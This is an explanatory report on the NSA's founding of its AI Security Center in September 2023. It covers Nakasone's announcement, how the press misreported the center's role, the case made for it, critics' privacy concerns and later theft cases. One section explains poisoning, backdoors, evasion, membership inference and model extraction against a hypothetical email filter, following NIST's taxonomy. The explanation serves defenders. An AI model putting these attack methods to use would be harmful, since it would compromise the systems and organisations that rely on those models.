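# The Founding of the NSA Artificial Intelligence Security Center, September 2023

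## What the NSA announced in September 2023

The Artificial Intelligence Security Center is a unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. Its job is to help protect American AI systems from attack and theft. Army Gen. Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the unit on 28 September 2023 at a lunch at the National Press Club in Washington. The unit, which Nakasone mostly called the AI Security Center, would be part of the NSA's existing Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with companies and other partners on cyber threats.

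The lunch was ticketed and open to non-members. The program in the National Press Club's *NPC Headliners Luncheon* (2023) allotted an hour for the speech and questions. The club's event page has no recording or transcript, so the wording of the speech comes from journalists' quotations, which overlap heavily but differ in small ways. For example, Breaking Defense, which printed the longest extracts, quotes Nakasone as calling for ways "to counter the threat" to AI systems, while Defense One's *NSA to stand up AI security center* has "to encounter the threat" in the same passage.

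### The agency and its director

The NSA has two missions, signals intelligence and cybersecurity, which NSA's *Mission & Combat Support* groups under cryptology, the making and breaking of codes. Signals intelligence means intercepting communications and other electronic signals to gather intelligence. Cybersecurity is the defensive mission, and it includes producing the codes that protect American weapons and military communications. The two missions can help each other. For example, an analyst who reads a foreign hacking unit's messages may learn which American network it plans to break into, and a defender can then fix the vulnerability. The AI Security Center is part of the cybersecurity mission, but it was to use what signals intelligence collects.

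Nakasone also headed US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in cyberspace. He had led both organizations since May 2018. The arrangement puts one person in charge of cyber-defense, cyber-offense and signals intelligence, according to the Associated Press' *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023).

The announcement focused on national security systems and the computer systems of the defense industrial base. National security systems are US government systems that handle classified information or are critical to military and intelligence work. More than 50 departments and agencies own or operate them, according to the agency's annual cybersecurity review, NSA (2023). The defense industrial base consists of the companies that supply the US military. Small businesses make up more than 70 percent of it, according to the same review, and they generally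 lack the resources to hold off a foreign government's hackers alone.

As National Manager, a role that dates to a 1990 presidential directive, the NSA director helps oversee the security of national security systems. In January 2022 President Biden signed a memorandum, published by Lawfare (2022), that considerably strengthened the role. It allowed the National Manager to send another agency's head an emergency directive when a system faced a substantial threat. Together with the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence, the National Manager could also issue a "binding operational directive" against any known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or risk. Either directive could require "any lawful action" in the operation of a system in order to protect it. The agency that owned the system remained responsible for its day-to-day protection.

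Nakasone held those powers in September 2023, but they have since changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12*, of June 2026, rescinded both earlier documents. The NSA director is still National Manager and can still issue emergency directives, but an interagency committee that includes the director now has the power to issue the other kind.

### The tasks

Nakasone described AI security as protecting AI systems "from learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing". The three verbs match familiar kinds of attack. A system learns the wrong thing when somebody plants false examples in its training data. It does the wrong thing when an attacker feeds it an input designed to fool it, such as an image altered so that the software mistakes a truck for a bus. It reveals the wrong thing when a user extracts confidential material that it absorbed in training. Nakasone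 then widened the definition, in the passage that Breaking Defense quotes, to cover "digital attacks, theft and damage" across a system's whole life. All of these threats come from an adversary. Harm that an AI system might do without being attacked is a separate problem, usually called AI safety, and is not among the tasks that the press reported.

The first of those tasks was to serve as the NSA's "focal point" for applying foreign intelligence to the protection of AI. According to the NSA's review, published that December, the center would use signals intelligence to help industry understand how adversaries "use and target AI". This is the only task on the list that a university or a standards body could not take on, because neither collects signals intelligence.

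Nakasone next turned to guidance, saying the center would be "contributing to the development" of best practices, guidelines, principles, evaluation methodology and risk frameworks. That wording leaves room for other bodies to write them and does not oblige anyone to follow them. Best practices, guidelines and principles are advice on how to build and run a system securely. An evaluation methodology is a procedure for testing whether a system is secure, so that two testers who examine the same model can compare results. A risk framework helps an organization work out what could go wrong with a system, how likely and serious each failure is, and which to deal with first.

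The center would also help companies protect their intellectual property, which for an AI developer means mainly the trained model, but also the code and methods that produced it. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes the promise that the center would help industry understand the threats to its property and "collaborate to help prevent and eradicate threats". This wording made the NSA a partner in the work, but some coverage described a stronger role for the center. Blaze Media's *NSA to launch AI Security Center to oversee development and integration* says the center itself "will assess and eradicate" the threats.

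Nakasone said the center would work "closely" with US industry, national laboratories, universities, the other intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and "select foreign partners". The reports do not identify the foreign partners or explain what working closely would involve, whether joint research, shared warnings or simply meetings.

Nakasone said the "end goal" of all this was to promote the secure development, integration and adoption of AI in national security systems and the defense industrial base. This could mean that the center would secure AI that the military and its suppliers were going to adopt anyway, or that it would also encourage them to adopt it. Nakasone did not say which he meant in the passages that reporters quoted. An office that also encouraged adoption might be slower to tell a military customer that a system was not ready.

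The announcement was largely a reorganization of existing work. "NSA is consolidating its various AI security-related activities into a new entity," Nakasone said, according to Inside Defense. He referred only to security-related activities, and nothing in the quoted speech moved the NSA's other uses of AI, such as intelligence work, into the center. Matishak, in *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says*, wrote more broadly that the agency was consolidating "its various artificial intelligence efforts", which would have made for a much larger unit.

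### "Oversee" or "promote"

The Defense Department, of which the NSA is part, introduced a bigger discrepancy in its news service's story on the speech. *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* (Clark, 2023) described the center in its first sentence as an entity "to oversee the development and integration of artificial intelligence capabilities" in national security systems. A photo caption beside the story repeated the phrase.

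Nakasone does not use the verb "oversee" in any of the press quotations. He said the center would be a focal point, contribute to guidance, help and collaborate, and promote secure development. Overseeing a program normally includes some power to correct or stop it, which Nakasone did not claim for the center. Most likely, "promoting the secure development, integration, and adoption" was shortened to "oversee the development and integration", and the word "secure" was lost. Clark's second paragraph follows Nakasone closely, with its focal point and its aim of "promoting the secure adoption" of AI, so both versions appear within a few lines of each other in the story.

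Other outlets picked up the first version. ExecutiveGov, a trade site, cited the department's story but changed "oversee" to "manage" and attributed the claim to Nakasone. Blaze Media put "oversee" in its headline. In *NSA Announces New AI Security Center*, Murdock told readers of the Daily Wire that the center would "further develop and integrate AI in federal intelligence", which misdescribes a unit for protecting AI as one for building it. The department used the "oversee" wording again in a later story on Nakasone, which the 315th Airlift Wing carried on its website.

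The NSA itself made only the narrower claim. An agency spokesperson described the launch as a consolidation of AI security work, in a statement that Blaze Media reprinted. Nakasone and Rob Joyce, the NSA's director of cybersecurity, both discussed the center in letters in the agency's December review, but neither wrote that it would oversee anything. Nakasone wrote about consolidating and working with partners, and Joyce wrote about a "focal point" for developing guidance.

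MeriTalk reported that Nakasone cited the NSA's authorities as National Manager among the reasons the agency suited the task. Those authorities included the power to give other agencies binding orders. If the Army ran an AI model with a dangerous flaw on a classified network, the National Manager could have ordered the Army to fix it or switch it off. But this power belonged to the director, and the orders had to concern security and applied to the operation of systems inside the government. It gave the NSA no say in which AI systems the Pentagon should develop or for what purpose, and no authority over a private company's research. In the passages the press quoted, Nakasone did not give this power to the center.

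So readers came away with different ideas of what the NSA had created. Those who read Nakasone's words learned of an advisory and coordinating office for defending AI systems. Those who saw only the department's opening sentence, or a headline taken from it, could reasonably conclude that a spy agency now supervised how the government built and used AI. Such supervision would raise questions that an advisory office barely does, such as who would hold the agency to account and whether the arrangement would extend its reach into surveillance. Critics who asked these questions in the autumn of 2023 may have been responding to a power that Nakasone had not announced. The Washington Times (2023) gave a description somewhere between the two, calling the center a "main hub for scrutinizing and testing AI". Nakasone's quoted list has the center helping to work out how to test AI rather than doing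 the testing itself.

### What Nakasone left open

Matishak noted that Nakasone did not name a leader for the center in his speech or indicate how large it might grow, and Defense One added that he gave no timeline for when it would be fully operational. These gaps made the announcement hard to judge, because the description would have fit either an office of ten people who edit guidance documents or one of several hundred who test models and brief companies.

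Nakasone also took audience questions on subjects beyond the center, including whether the United States had detected Russia or China trying to influence the 2024 presidential election. According to the Associated Press, he answered, "We haven't seen that yet," and added that many other countries would vote before then and that Washington would work with allies to deter interference. He advised the public to be vigilant about deepfakes, which are realistic fake video, images or audio made with AI. He also said his staff were making sure they understood adversaries' techniques, and Defense One reported that the center would help them do so.

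That last answer does not fit easily with his definition of AI security, because protecting AI systems from attack does not stop someone from using a working system to deceive voters with a deepfake of a candidate. The center's intelligence task best reconciles the two, since the NSA later described it as including the study of how adversaries use and target AI. Even so, within an hour of being announced, the center had taken on a task that its name and his definition did not obviously cover.

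Nakasone was also asked about using AI to automate threat analysis and alerts. He replied that American intelligence and defense agencies already used AI, but said, "AI helps us, but our decisions are made by humans." The Associated Press quotes him as calling this "an important distinction". He was describing how the agencies used AI in their own work, and did not give the center a role in ensuring that humans made the decisions. In the quoted portion, he also did not say which decisions he meant. An analyst who approves an alert makes a decision in one sense, but software that ranked, filtered and summarized the alert has done much to shape that decision.

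Nakasone did not stay in charge long enough to fill in most of the missing details. The Associated Press already called him the outgoing director and reported that his deputy, Air Force Lt. Gen. Timothy Haugh, was in line to lead both the NSA and Cyber Command. According to The Cipher Brief's *General Paul Nakasone (Ret.)*, he left both posts in February 2024, a little over four months after the lunch.

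## The NSA's case for the center and its placement

Nakasone traced the AI Security Center to an internal study that the NSA had finished only weeks before the lunch. He used the study to argue that foreign governments would soon attack American AI systems and that the NSA was well suited to help defend those systems.

### The study behind the decision

The study grew out of a plan for the NSA's own use of AI. In July 2023 George Barnes, then the NSA's deputy director, said the agency was drafting an "AI roadmap", which Federal News Network described as a guide to its internal use of the technology. Janes (2023) also quoted him as saying the agency had to understand how adversaries were "going to use it against us".

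Nakasone announced on 5 September, at the Billington Cybersecurity Summit in Washington, that the study was complete. According to MeriTalk, which gave the fullest account, it took 60 days and had three parts. Staff looked at where the NSA already used AI, mainly in signals intelligence, and where else it might use it, in cybersecurity and in business functions such as accounting. The agency also talked to American companies that owned valuable AI technology. Finally, it considered safeguards, the part on which it seems to have settled the least. Nakasone listed subjects the agency still had to examine, including policy, governance, infrastructure, workforce training and security.

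The talks with companies led to the conclusion closest to the center's later purpose. Nakasone said the NSA had a "tremendous responsibility" to make sure American AI companies "understand that they are the targets of foreign entities". README, a news site run by a security company, reported his remarks in *AI’s peril and promise for policymakers and cyber defenders*.

Three weeks later, at the Press Club, Nakasone presented security, previously one item on a list, as the finding that justified a new unit. He said the study had shown a "clear need" to focus on AI security, according to Matishak. The Associated Press reported that the study had identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge. The September accounts are compatible, since a review of how to use AI could well conclude that the agency should also protect it. But a 60-day review of an agency's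 own plans is not a threat assessment, and in the passages that reporters quoted, Nakasone cited no attack on an AI system.

US Cyber Command had done a separate review. Congress had told it to produce a five-year plan for using AI in cyberspace operations, and Nakasone confirmed that the plan existed but gave no specifics, according to Matishak's *NSA, Cyber Command recently wrapped studies on AI use, director says*. The finding about AI security came from the NSA's study. The NSA's own article on the summit, *GEN Nakasone Offers Insight into Future of Cybersecurity and SIGINT* (2023), does not separate the two studies and refers to a single blueprint for "the Command and Agency".

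The NSA did not publish the study when it announced the center. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) requested it in March 2024 under the Freedom of Information Act and sued the following month. The ACLU's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2024) says the government had not released any of the NSA's recent AI studies, roadmaps or plans, "even in redacted form". The request had separate entries for a roadmap that Congress required, Barnes's roadmap, Nakasone's roadmap and "strategic study", the five-year plan and the 60-day study. Outsiders could not tell whether these were only two documents or at least five. In June 2025 the parties to two lawsuits over the NSA's and the Defense Department's use of AI told the courts that they were still negotiating requests or that production of records had begun, according to *Parties* (Mealey's, 2025).

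The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General now offers a copy of a related classified report, *Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency's Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), in its public reading room. The report predates the study by almost a year, so it cannot contain the study's conclusions.

### The threat argument

Nakasone began with the growing use of AI in American defense. In the passage Defense One printed, he said, without giving figures, that the owners of national security systems and the defense industrial base were "increasingly acquiring, developing, and integrating AI capabilities". This matters because each new AI system gives attackers another target. For example, if a company uses software to decide which emails are safe, an attacker could try to fool that software.

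His next premise was that adversaries were already "moving quickly to develop and apply their own AI", and he said "we anticipate they will begin to explore and exploit vulnerabilities" in American and allied systems. The words "will begin" suggest that the NSA had not yet seen much of this, or was not ready to discuss it in public. Breaking Defense presented the forecast as current fact when it paraphrased the study, writing that adversaries "are moving quickly to exploit" the vulnerabilities. Its readers could easily have concluded that the center was a response to attacks already under way.

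Nakasone also warned about theft, singling out China. The United States led the world in AI, he said, but "this lead should not be taken for granted". Clark quotes him as saying that adversaries had stolen and exploited American intellectual property "for decades" and "will seek to co-opt our advances in AI". The forecast of theft was better supported than the one about exploiting vulnerabilities, because it extended an old pattern to a new target. Some AI developers shared the concern. The Washington Times reported that the AI lab Google DeepMind had told members of Congress in May that worries about China were making it rethink how it published its research.

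The last step in the argument was that the NSA had the means to respond. It collected signals intelligence, its director was National Manager, and it already worked with many defense contractors. Nakasone said the National Manager role and the ties to contractors gave the agency "particular responsibilities" for AI security. All three claims about the NSA were accurate in 2023, but whether they made it the best place for the work is a matter of judgment.

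The argument holds even if attacks have not yet begun. Someone who tampers with training data may wait years to exploit the flaw, and by the time anyone noticed an attack, the military could be relying on many compromised systems. Jen Easterly, then director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian cyber defense agency, told the Billington summit that developers had put cost, performance and features ahead of security for 40 years. The result, she said, was "an internet full of malware", and she feared that AI would go the same way. If she was right, it made sense to prepare before the evidence was complete, especially when the first step was to consolidate existing work in an office that mainly gave advice.

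### Three ways for an AI system to fail

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that develops technical standards, has since published definitions of attacks that fit Nakasone's "learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing" well. This matching is an interpretation, because Nakasone did not cite a taxonomy in the quoted passages, and NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), also classifies attacks by features such as how much the attacker knows.

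A contractor that makes parts for military aircraft might use an AI filter to catch malicious email. The filter was trained on thousands of old messages labeled "malicious" or "legitimate", and the contractor regularly retrains it on new mail.

Poisoning, which NIST defines as an attack during the training stage, teaches the filter the wrong thing. For instance, an attacker could send the contractor a flood of junk mail padded with words from ordinary business letters. Once the filter has learned to associate those words with junk, it starts to block real orders and invoices, and staff may stop using it. Researchers designed such an attack on spam filters in 2008. A backdoor is harder to notice, because the attacker plants examples that teach the filter to let through any message containing a certain phrase while it handles all other mail normally. Poisoning is difficult because the attacker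 needs some control over training, but it has happened outside the laboratory. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious messages would get through.

An AI system can be made to do the wrong thing through evasion. For example, an attacker rewords a malicious email until the filter accepts it, while the employee who opens it still sees a convincing invoice. Evasion doesn't always take much skill. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial tool for detecting phishing pages, fake web pages that trick people into giving up passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the tool had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered with simple tricks, such as cropping or blurring an image, to deceive it.

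The filter reveals the wrong thing when an attacker uses its responses to learn about its training data or design, which NIST calls a privacy attack. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular message was in the training data. A spy who had bought a supposedly leaked email could use this to check whether the contractor had really received it. In model extraction, the attacker submits many test messages and uses the filter's responses to infer how it works or to build an imitation. Vassilev and colleagues report that this method cannot produce an exact copy and that even a functionally equivalent one generally requires a prohibitive amount of computation. But a rough imitation can be enough. Researchers got past the email protection system of the security company Proofpoint by training their own model and using what they learned from it to attack the real system.

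That case also shows that one of the three failures can help cause another, since an imitation of the filter helps the attacker evade it. A backdoor also links them, because the attacker first corrupts the training data and then has to send a message containing the chosen phrase.

Nakasone's definition covers an important kind of attack that NIST's taxonomy leaves out. It includes theft of an AI model, so it applies if an intruder breaks into the contractor's server and copies the file that contains the filter. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the computers that run AI to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies.

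### The Cybersecurity Collaboration Center

The NSA placed the AI Security Center within its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. It had established the collaboration center in December 2020 to help protect the defense industrial base, according to AFCEA's *NSA Collaboration Center Cuts Cybersecurity Chaos*. The collaboration center was a response to a gap in the NSA's view of American networks. US law and policy limit that view, so foreign hackers who worked through computers inside the United States could escape the agency's notice. Nakasone called this a "blind spot" in testimony to Congress in March 2021.

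Companies can see their own networks, and the NSA can see some of what foreign hackers do abroad. If intercepted messages show that a hacking unit uses a particular server, for example, the NSA can give a company the server's address so it can check whether any of its machines have contacted it. The company can then tell the NSA what it found, which may lead analysts to another server.

This required the NSA to work more openly than it was used to. It put the Collaboration Center in a business park outside its fence and invited company experts to sit beside its analysts. CBS News' *Secretive NSA opens doors to new "collaboration center" as cyberthreats mount*, a report on a press visit in June 2021, describes a building with Wi-Fi and plenty of windows, both unusual for the agency, and some classified rooms for partners with security clearances. In 2021 the center also told Microsoft about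 a series of critical flaws in its Exchange email software so that the company could fix them. CBS News notes that in the past the NSA would probably have kept such flaws to itself for possible use in spying.

The number of partners rose from fewer than 10 to more than 100 in the first year, according to NSA (2021). Morgan Adamski, who ran the Collaboration Center, later put it at more than 1,000, MeriTalk reported. The center's services to contractors include a filter on the system that computers use to look up internet addresses, which blocks the connection when an employee clicks on a link to a known malicious site. Forty contractors used the filter in the first year, and it blocked more than 6.5 million malicious domains. The NSA now also offers contractors free threat intelligence and automated tests that probe their internal networks for weaknesses.

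These figures measure activity, not how many break-ins the work prevented. As an example of a result, Nakasone said that in 2022 the Collaboration Center had enabled the NSA and private analysts to stop known Chinese government hackers from breaching part of the defense industrial base. The Washington Times, which reported the claim, did not identify the target or say how the defenders had stopped the hackers. If Nakasone's account is right, the case is good evidence that sharing intelligence with companies can work. But nothing in the newspaper's report suggests that the hackers were after an AI system, so the case is weaker evidence that the NSA could protect one.

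The placement gave the AI Security Center an existing network of partners, but that network did not include every company it needed. According to the NSA's 2021 account, the Collaboration Center served defense companies and their major service providers. That left out AI developers that neither did defense work nor supplied companies that did, even if they owned the technology that Nakasone expected foreign spies to steal. The NSA had talked to leading AI companies during its study, but it would still have to build lasting partnerships with them.

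### Is AI security a branch of cybersecurity?

Nakasone justified the placement by saying that AI security "is principally a cybersecurity responsibility". The agency still takes much the same view. *Super Intelligence Security Center*, an NSA web page titled with the center's 2026 name, calls the work "an extension of secure software development practices". This description fits theft prevention well, but it fits corrupted training data only partly and manipulated behavior least of all.

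A thief who wants the contractor's filter will most likely try to break into the computer that stores it. The defenses are those used for any valuable file, such as encryption, restricted access and monitoring for intruders, and the NSA has long experience with them. Extraction through repeated queries is harder to stop. The contractor can limit the number of queries and look for suspicious patterns, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that "motivated and well-resourced attackers" can get around such measures, and a foreign intelligence service is both. Differential privacy protects against leaks of training data by mathematically limiting how much anyone can learn about a single training record. It usually makes the model somewhat less accurate, and it does not prevent extraction of the model.

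Ordinary security can also protect stored training data by controlling who may change it and keeping records that expose tampering. But the contractor's filter learns from incoming mail, so an attacker can poison it without breaking into anything. The contractor therefore needs machine learning techniques, such as testing each new example and leaving it out if it makes the filter less accurate. This works better against crude attacks than against a few carefully chosen examples. Vassilev and colleagues call attacks aimed at a few specific messages "notoriously challenging" to defend against.

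Evasion depends least on the weaknesses that cybersecurity normally deals with. The malicious email arrives through the usual channel, the software runs as its makers intended, and there may be no bug to fix. The best-known defense is adversarial training, in which developers train the model to classify deceptive examples correctly. It is expensive and usually makes the model less accurate on normal inputs. Many other proposed defenses have failed when researchers attacked them seriously, and one team got past 13. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that building models that resist evasion and remain accurate is still an open problem. They contrast this with cryptography, the NSA's traditional specialty, in which mathematicians can often prove a method secure under stated conditions. No comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms.

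Conventional defenses can still limit the damage. If a malicious email gets past the contractor's filter, the Collaboration Center's address service may block the link inside it. But making the filter harder to fool takes expertise in machine learning, which a team of network defenders may not have. Defense One's *NSA ‘recently completed’ AI strategic study, director says* reported that Nakasone had told the Billington summit the NSA used AI "primarily within our signals intelligence mission". Much of the agency's practical experience with AI was therefore probably outside its cybersecurity mission, where the new center was placed.

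## How supporters and critics responded

Most early reports on the AI Security Center did little more than relay Nakasone's speech. The Associated Press, Matishak and Breaking Defense's *NSA chief announces new AI Security Center* (2023) quoted nobody outside the NSA about the new unit. The security expert Bruce Schneier reposted part of the Associated Press story on his blog in *NSA AI Security Center* (2023) without giving an opinion.

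A few outlets asked outsiders for their views on the center over the following week. None quoted a civil liberties group or a member of Congress, and the ACLU did not request the NSA's AI studies until March 2024. So the arguments come from a handful of people, most of whom gave a reporter only a few sentences.

### The case for centralizing

Gregory Allen made the most specific argument for the center. He ran the Wadhwani Center, the AI arm of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and had been policy director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. According to Axios' *NSA's new project takes aim at foreign AI hacks* (2023), Allen said that few people can build AI systems and even fewer can secure them. He said the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies did not have enough of these people, and that centralizing the work would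 help ensure that they were "working on the most important problems".

If the NSA had six people who could test an AI model for backdoors, each in a different office, one of them might spend a month on an office chatbot while nobody checked a model that sorts satellite images for the military. A single manager could move that person to the more important job.

But gathering six experts in one office makes better use of them without adding to their number, and the offices they leave lose people who knew their systems. Allen was also describing a shortage across the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, while Nakasone had announced a consolidation of the NSA's own work, so an Army expert would stay in the Army. The shortage also doesn't show that the NSA is the right place to gather experts, since the same reasoning would support a central office elsewhere in the Pentagon.

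Emily Phelps, a director at the security company Cyware, also favored centralizing. In The CyberWire's *NSA will establish an AI Security Center* (2023), she said it could speed up development while ensuring that "vulnerabilities are addressed quickly". She did not explain how the center, which mainly gives advice, would get others to fix vulnerabilities.

Tom Uren, who writes the newsletter Seriously Risky Business, gave the fullest defense of the center's placement. In *NSA Wants to Protect America's AI Edge*, Uren (2023) called it "a good move" to bring the NSA's AI efforts together where the agency could work more easily with outsiders. Uren agreed with Nakasone that AI security was mainly a cybersecurity responsibility. AI security might need new tools, but Uren expected traditional cybersecurity methods and ways of thinking to carry over, which is a reasonable expectation for theft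 but less so for evasion.

Yet Uren saw a gap even in the protection against theft. China also used human spies and insiders to acquire technology, and Uren warned that America's advantage might be "stolen by people rather than by packets". For example, an engineer with access to a company's model files could copy them to a personal account. Because this requires no foreign hacker, the NSA might intercept no sign of it. The company could restrict access and watch for unusual downloads, and the NSA could advise it on both. But the employer is responsible for vetting staff, and it is mainly the FBI that catches spies inside the United States.

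Uren described this as work "outside Nakasone's purview", so his criticism was of American policy more than of the center. It still affects how to judge the center, because American models could be stolen even if the NSA did its part well.

### Had the threat arrived?

Axios cautioned that many of the threats "have seemingly not yet materialized", which fits Nakasone's forecast that adversaries "will begin" to exploit weaknesses in AI systems. Axios was right to say "many" rather than "all", since attackers had tried to corrupt Gmail's spam filter years earlier.

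Allen thought the government should prepare anyway. He said Russia and China had both "demonstrated an interest in developing these competencies", meaning the ability to target AI systems. That interest, even without an attack, is a good enough reason to prepare if preparing costs little. The cost was hard to judge because Nakasone had not said how many people the center would employ.

Some of the evidence in the coverage concerned adversaries using AI as a weapon, rather than attacks on American AI systems. Axios cited a suspected Chinese disinformation campaign, identified by Microsoft the month before, that used AI-generated images. Fox News cited a Department of Homeland Security assessment that hackers were using AI to develop new tools and reach more victims. Even if the center made every Pentagon model impossible to steal or fool, a propagandist could still make fake pictures with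 another image generator. The center's intelligence work might help track such people, but these examples do little to support its main purpose.

### Praise and blame for intelligence work

Fox News published both the warmest praise and the harshest criticism of the center. Christopher Alexander, chief analytics officer of Pioneer Development Group, called it "desperately needed for intelligence analysis". He argued that an obscure detail can complete an intelligence estimate only if someone finds it. He said AI could do the work of thousands of junior analysts around the clock and would later improve predictions too.

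To illustrate his point that software can notice patterns people miss, Alexander said that the size of buttons coming out of German factories had helped Allied intelligence foresee the attack that began the Battle of the Bulge in 1944. The example is odd because that attack surprised most Allied commanders and is usually remembered as an intelligence failure, though his general point does not depend on it.

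Ziven Havens, policy director at the conservative Bull Moose Project, said the center "has the potential to bolster America's national security". Havens argued that China's progress left the United States "no choice but to lead the way" in developing and using AI. Securing American models helps the country lead only indirectly, by making them harder to copy.

Jon Schweppe, policy director of the American Principles Project, a conservative advocacy group, opposed giving the NSA a larger role. "Nobody is clamoring for more data mining and invasion of privacy," he told Fox News. He pointed to the agency's mass collection of data, which the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Schweppe called the NSA "a corrupt bureaucratic agency" and said Congress should limit its domestic spying, not give it "a de facto green light".

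An NSA spokesperson told Fox News that the agency's "culture of compliance and protection of privacy and civil liberties" would be the foundation of the center's work, and that the NSA was simply consolidating its existing AI security activities. The second point is the better answer to Schweppe, because combining existing teams does not by itself give an agency more power. The appeal to culture was unlikely to persuade him, since his complaint was that the culture had already failed. The printed statement mentioned no rule or outside check that would apply to the center.

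Alexander and Schweppe were arguing about whether the NSA should use AI to analyze intelligence, which was not one of the center's announced tasks. The NSA already used AI in this way, and that work did not depend on the center. The center's existence would therefore not determine whether the NSA did the data mining that Schweppe feared or gained the tireless analysts that Alexander wanted.

The coverage may have contributed to the confusion. Fox News said the center would also protect "the homeland from external AI-related threats", a much wider job than Nakasone described. The Washington Times opened by saying the NSA was getting "an artificial intelligence makeover", then moved on to plans for all American spies to use AI. Blaze Media later repeated Schweppe's criticism and the NSA's statement but left out Alexander and Havens, so it covered only the privacy side of the argument.

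### The surveillance question and Section 702

According to Murdock, a reporter at the lunch had already asked Nakasone whether Americans should stop the expansion of the surveillance society, given AI's potential to curtail personal freedoms. "I'll leave that question for someone else to answer," he said. He added that the country needed to understand what its adversaries were doing and to balance this with civil liberties and privacy, which he thought the intelligence agencies did "very well".

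Murdock treated this as declining to answer. Nakasone gave his opinion of current practice but did not address what AI might change. When an agency collects more messages than its staff can read, the size of its staff limits how much it can examine. Alexander hoped for software that does the work of thousands of analysts, which would loosen that limit even if the law stayed the same. During a campus visit in November, Nakasone said that balancing security and civil liberties was an "and, not an or" (Dartmouth, *NSA Director Encourages Public Service During Campus Visit*, 2023).

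In the same Press Club speech, Nakasone urged Congress to renew Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which was due to expire at the end of 2023. Section 702 lets the United States collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, and this also picks up some Americans' messages. He had made the same request earlier in September. Defense One (2023) reported then that the authority had been linked to uncovering ransomware plots and disrupting fentanyl production, but that opponents, including some lawmakers, said the government had used it to collect Americans' data improperly.

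At the lunch, Nakasone said the President's Intelligence Advisory Board had found that Section 702 did not threaten Americans' civil liberties as long as the right culture, processes and oversight were in place. Murdock pointed out that the board had also recommended new limits in July, including an end to searches for evidence of crimes unrelated to national security. Murdock also reported that the surveillance court had found more than 278,000 misuses of the Section 702 database by the FBI and, in 2017, abuses by the NSA. Those findings make it harder to rely on culture alone, as the spokesperson's statement about the center seemed to do.

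Murdock thought Section 702 would be a "significant asset" for the center. This is plausible because the center was to draw on signals intelligence, some of which is collected under Section 702. Nakasone did not link Section 702 to the center in the passages that reporters quoted. If Murdock was right, the center would benefit from surveillance that it did not conduct itself.

The law was up for renewal again in 2026, with a deadline of 12 June, according to Techdirt. EPIC, a privacy group, connected that debate to AI, citing a news report that the government wanted Anthropic, an AI developer, to allow the analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans, such as their locations and web browsing. Schweppe's fear of AI-assisted data mining applies much more to that dispute than to the center.

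### Should companies confide in a spy agency?

A stronger privacy worry is about what companies would have to tell the center. Suppose an AI company discovers that a certain series of questions makes its model reveal what other customers have typed. The company wants to know whether foreign spies have found the same flaw, and the NSA may be able to find out. But the company has to describe the flaw to ask, and the NSA could then use it to spy on foreigners who rely on the same model. The same director was in charge of fixing such flaws and exploiting them.

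The NSA's decision to tell Microsoft about the Exchange flaws in 2021 offered some reassurance. A company that reports its own flaw can also protect itself by fixing it before or soon after telling the agency. Other information is harder to take back, such as how a model works, where the company stores it or what customer data the company holds.

Companies that fear the spying side of the agency could refuse to share such details, but the center would then have less information to work with and would protect them less well. Trust therefore matters even to someone who cares only about security. In the statement as Fox News printed it, the spokesperson did not say whether the center could pass companies' information to the spying side.

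Some of Schneier's readers raised related concerns in the comments under his post. One hoped that companies, laboratories and universities would be "wary of working too closely with the NSA". Another, who mentioned a career in defense contracting, wrote that the NSA sets standards and imposes them through other agencies. If that happened with AI, contractors might have to follow the center's advice even if it was officially voluntary. These comments are unverified and do not show how companies felt.

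In August 2026, a top NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The government's testing program was voluntary, and the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

### The points in dispute

The first dispute was over how real the threat was. If foreign governments stole or attacked American AI models, that would support Nakasone's forecast, but propaganda made with AI would not.

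Schweppe did not trust the NSA with more power, and the agency's supporters gave little reason why it should lead rather than another agency. Allen's argument would have supported any central office, and Uren wrote only that the NSA was "well placed to contribute" to the government's wider goals. Whether the NSA should lead depends partly on whether AI companies would trust it with their secrets.

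Uren and Nakasone both thought the center belonged in a cybersecurity office. Whether they were right depends on how much of its work turned out to be keeping intruders out of computers, and how much required machine learning experts or investigators who could catch an insider.

Allen and Phelps expected centralizing to produce results. If the center helped stop an attack, or its work led someone to fix a dangerous flaw, that would be better evidence of results than the number of its partners or published guides, which would not be enough on its own.

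## What later evidence says about the disputed points

### Has anyone stolen or attacked American AI?

On 29 January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets for the benefit of China. The conviction covered seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The stolen documents concerned AI chip technology, and Ding took them to build a startup in China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

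Between May 2022 and April 2023, while still employed at Google, Ding removed more than 2,000 pages from the company's systems. Prosecutors said Ding uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. Uren had this kind of theft in mind when he warned that people, and not just hackers, might steal America's advantage.

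The Ding case shows that theft was already a problem in the autumn of 2023, when Axios wrote that many of the threats had seemingly not materialized. It cannot show whether the AI Security Center works, because Ding had finished copying five months before Nakasone's speech. Google was also much better placed than the NSA to notice the uploads.

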